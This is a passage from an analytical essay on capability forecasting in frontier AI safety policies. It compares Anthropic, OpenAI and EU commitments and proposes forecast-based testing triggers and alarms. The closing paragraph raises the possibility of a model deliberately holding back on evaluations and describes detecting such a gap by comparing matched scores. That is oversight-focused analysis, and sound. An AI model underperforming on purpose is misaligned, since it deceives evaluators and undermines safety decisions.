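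The revision also changed what happens when Anthropic can't make its case. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner who scrutinises AI companies, objects that Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitment to slow or stop if it can't give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. If a forecast that a model will lack a capability proves wrong, there are therefore fewer automatic consequences than before.

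OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework* tied action to forecasts more directly, committing the company to harden its security once a model reached High risk or the company forecast that it would. This is a sensible use of a prediction, since a false alarm only brings the security work forward. OpenAI replaced that framework in April 2025, and its later decisions to apply stronger safeguards have depended instead on whether it can rule out that a model has reached a given level.

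The EU's code of practice is the most demanding of the three. Its signatories have to estimate when their models will reach a higher risk tier. They also have to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and the margin should reflect, among other things, how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. That comes close to asking for the calculation above, which a company can do only if it has kept and scored its old forecasts. But none of the three texts requires developers to publish their forecasts alongside the results. Governments may not provide a public record either. US agencies had until August 1, 2026, to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models.

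### Uses that survive

Predictions are more useful for decisions where a mistake does little harm, such as when to test. A developer can start full testing as soon as its forecast plus its worst past underestimate reaches the threshold, using whichever scale triggers the tests sooner. In the example above, with a forecast of 45% and a threshold of 70%, adding the underestimate on the percentage scale gives 65%, which doesn't trigger a test. Adding it on the odds scale gives a result within half a point of the threshold, so a cautious developer would test now. If the forecast was too high, the developer has paid for an unnecessary round of tests.

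Forecasts can also show which tests will soon be too easy to measure what models can do. METR could not put an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities because it lacked enough hard tasks that were ready to run. Writing such tasks takes months, and laboratory trials take longer, so an evaluator needs to start well before models reach the ceiling of the current tests. A forecast that the next model will score around 90% is accurate enough to show that this work should begin, even if it is off by ten points.

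A margin below a threshold is harder to get right, but the developer can at least compare it with how much scores changed between earlier models. In one of Anthropic's biology trials, biologists with doctorates used a model to plan how to recover a virus, and graders counted critical mistakes out of a possible 18. Anthropic treats an average below 1.8 as notable. Groups using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 mistakes, those using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, and those using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3. Another improvement as large as the last one, 2.3 mistakes, would bring the average to 2.0, still slightly above the threshold. Some of these differences are noise, since each group had only ten to twelve people and the time allowances differed. I would treat this margin as covering about one model generation.

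A large miss is most useful as an alarm. Suppose a developer has 19 settled forecasts and agrees in advance to stop and investigate whenever a new model beats its forecast by more than any earlier model did. If new models are exchangeable with the earlier ones, this will happen by chance about once in 20 models, which is a tolerable rate of false alarms. If they are not exchangeable, the record no longer works as proof of safety, but the alarm can detect the change.

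Anthropic did part of this with Mythos Preview, when it saw the jump on its index and interviewed staff to find the cause. But it had not committed beforehand to stopping if the prediction missed by a set amount, and by then its staff had been using an early version for weeks. An alarm of this kind has to go off on early snapshots, before the model has access to anything important.

A score far above or far below the forecast should prompt an investigation. A score far below it usually means a bad forecast or a broken test, but a model that was holding back would also produce one. OpenAI found Astra's gap by comparing scores on matched tasks, in effect using one score to predict another and investigating when the prediction failed.
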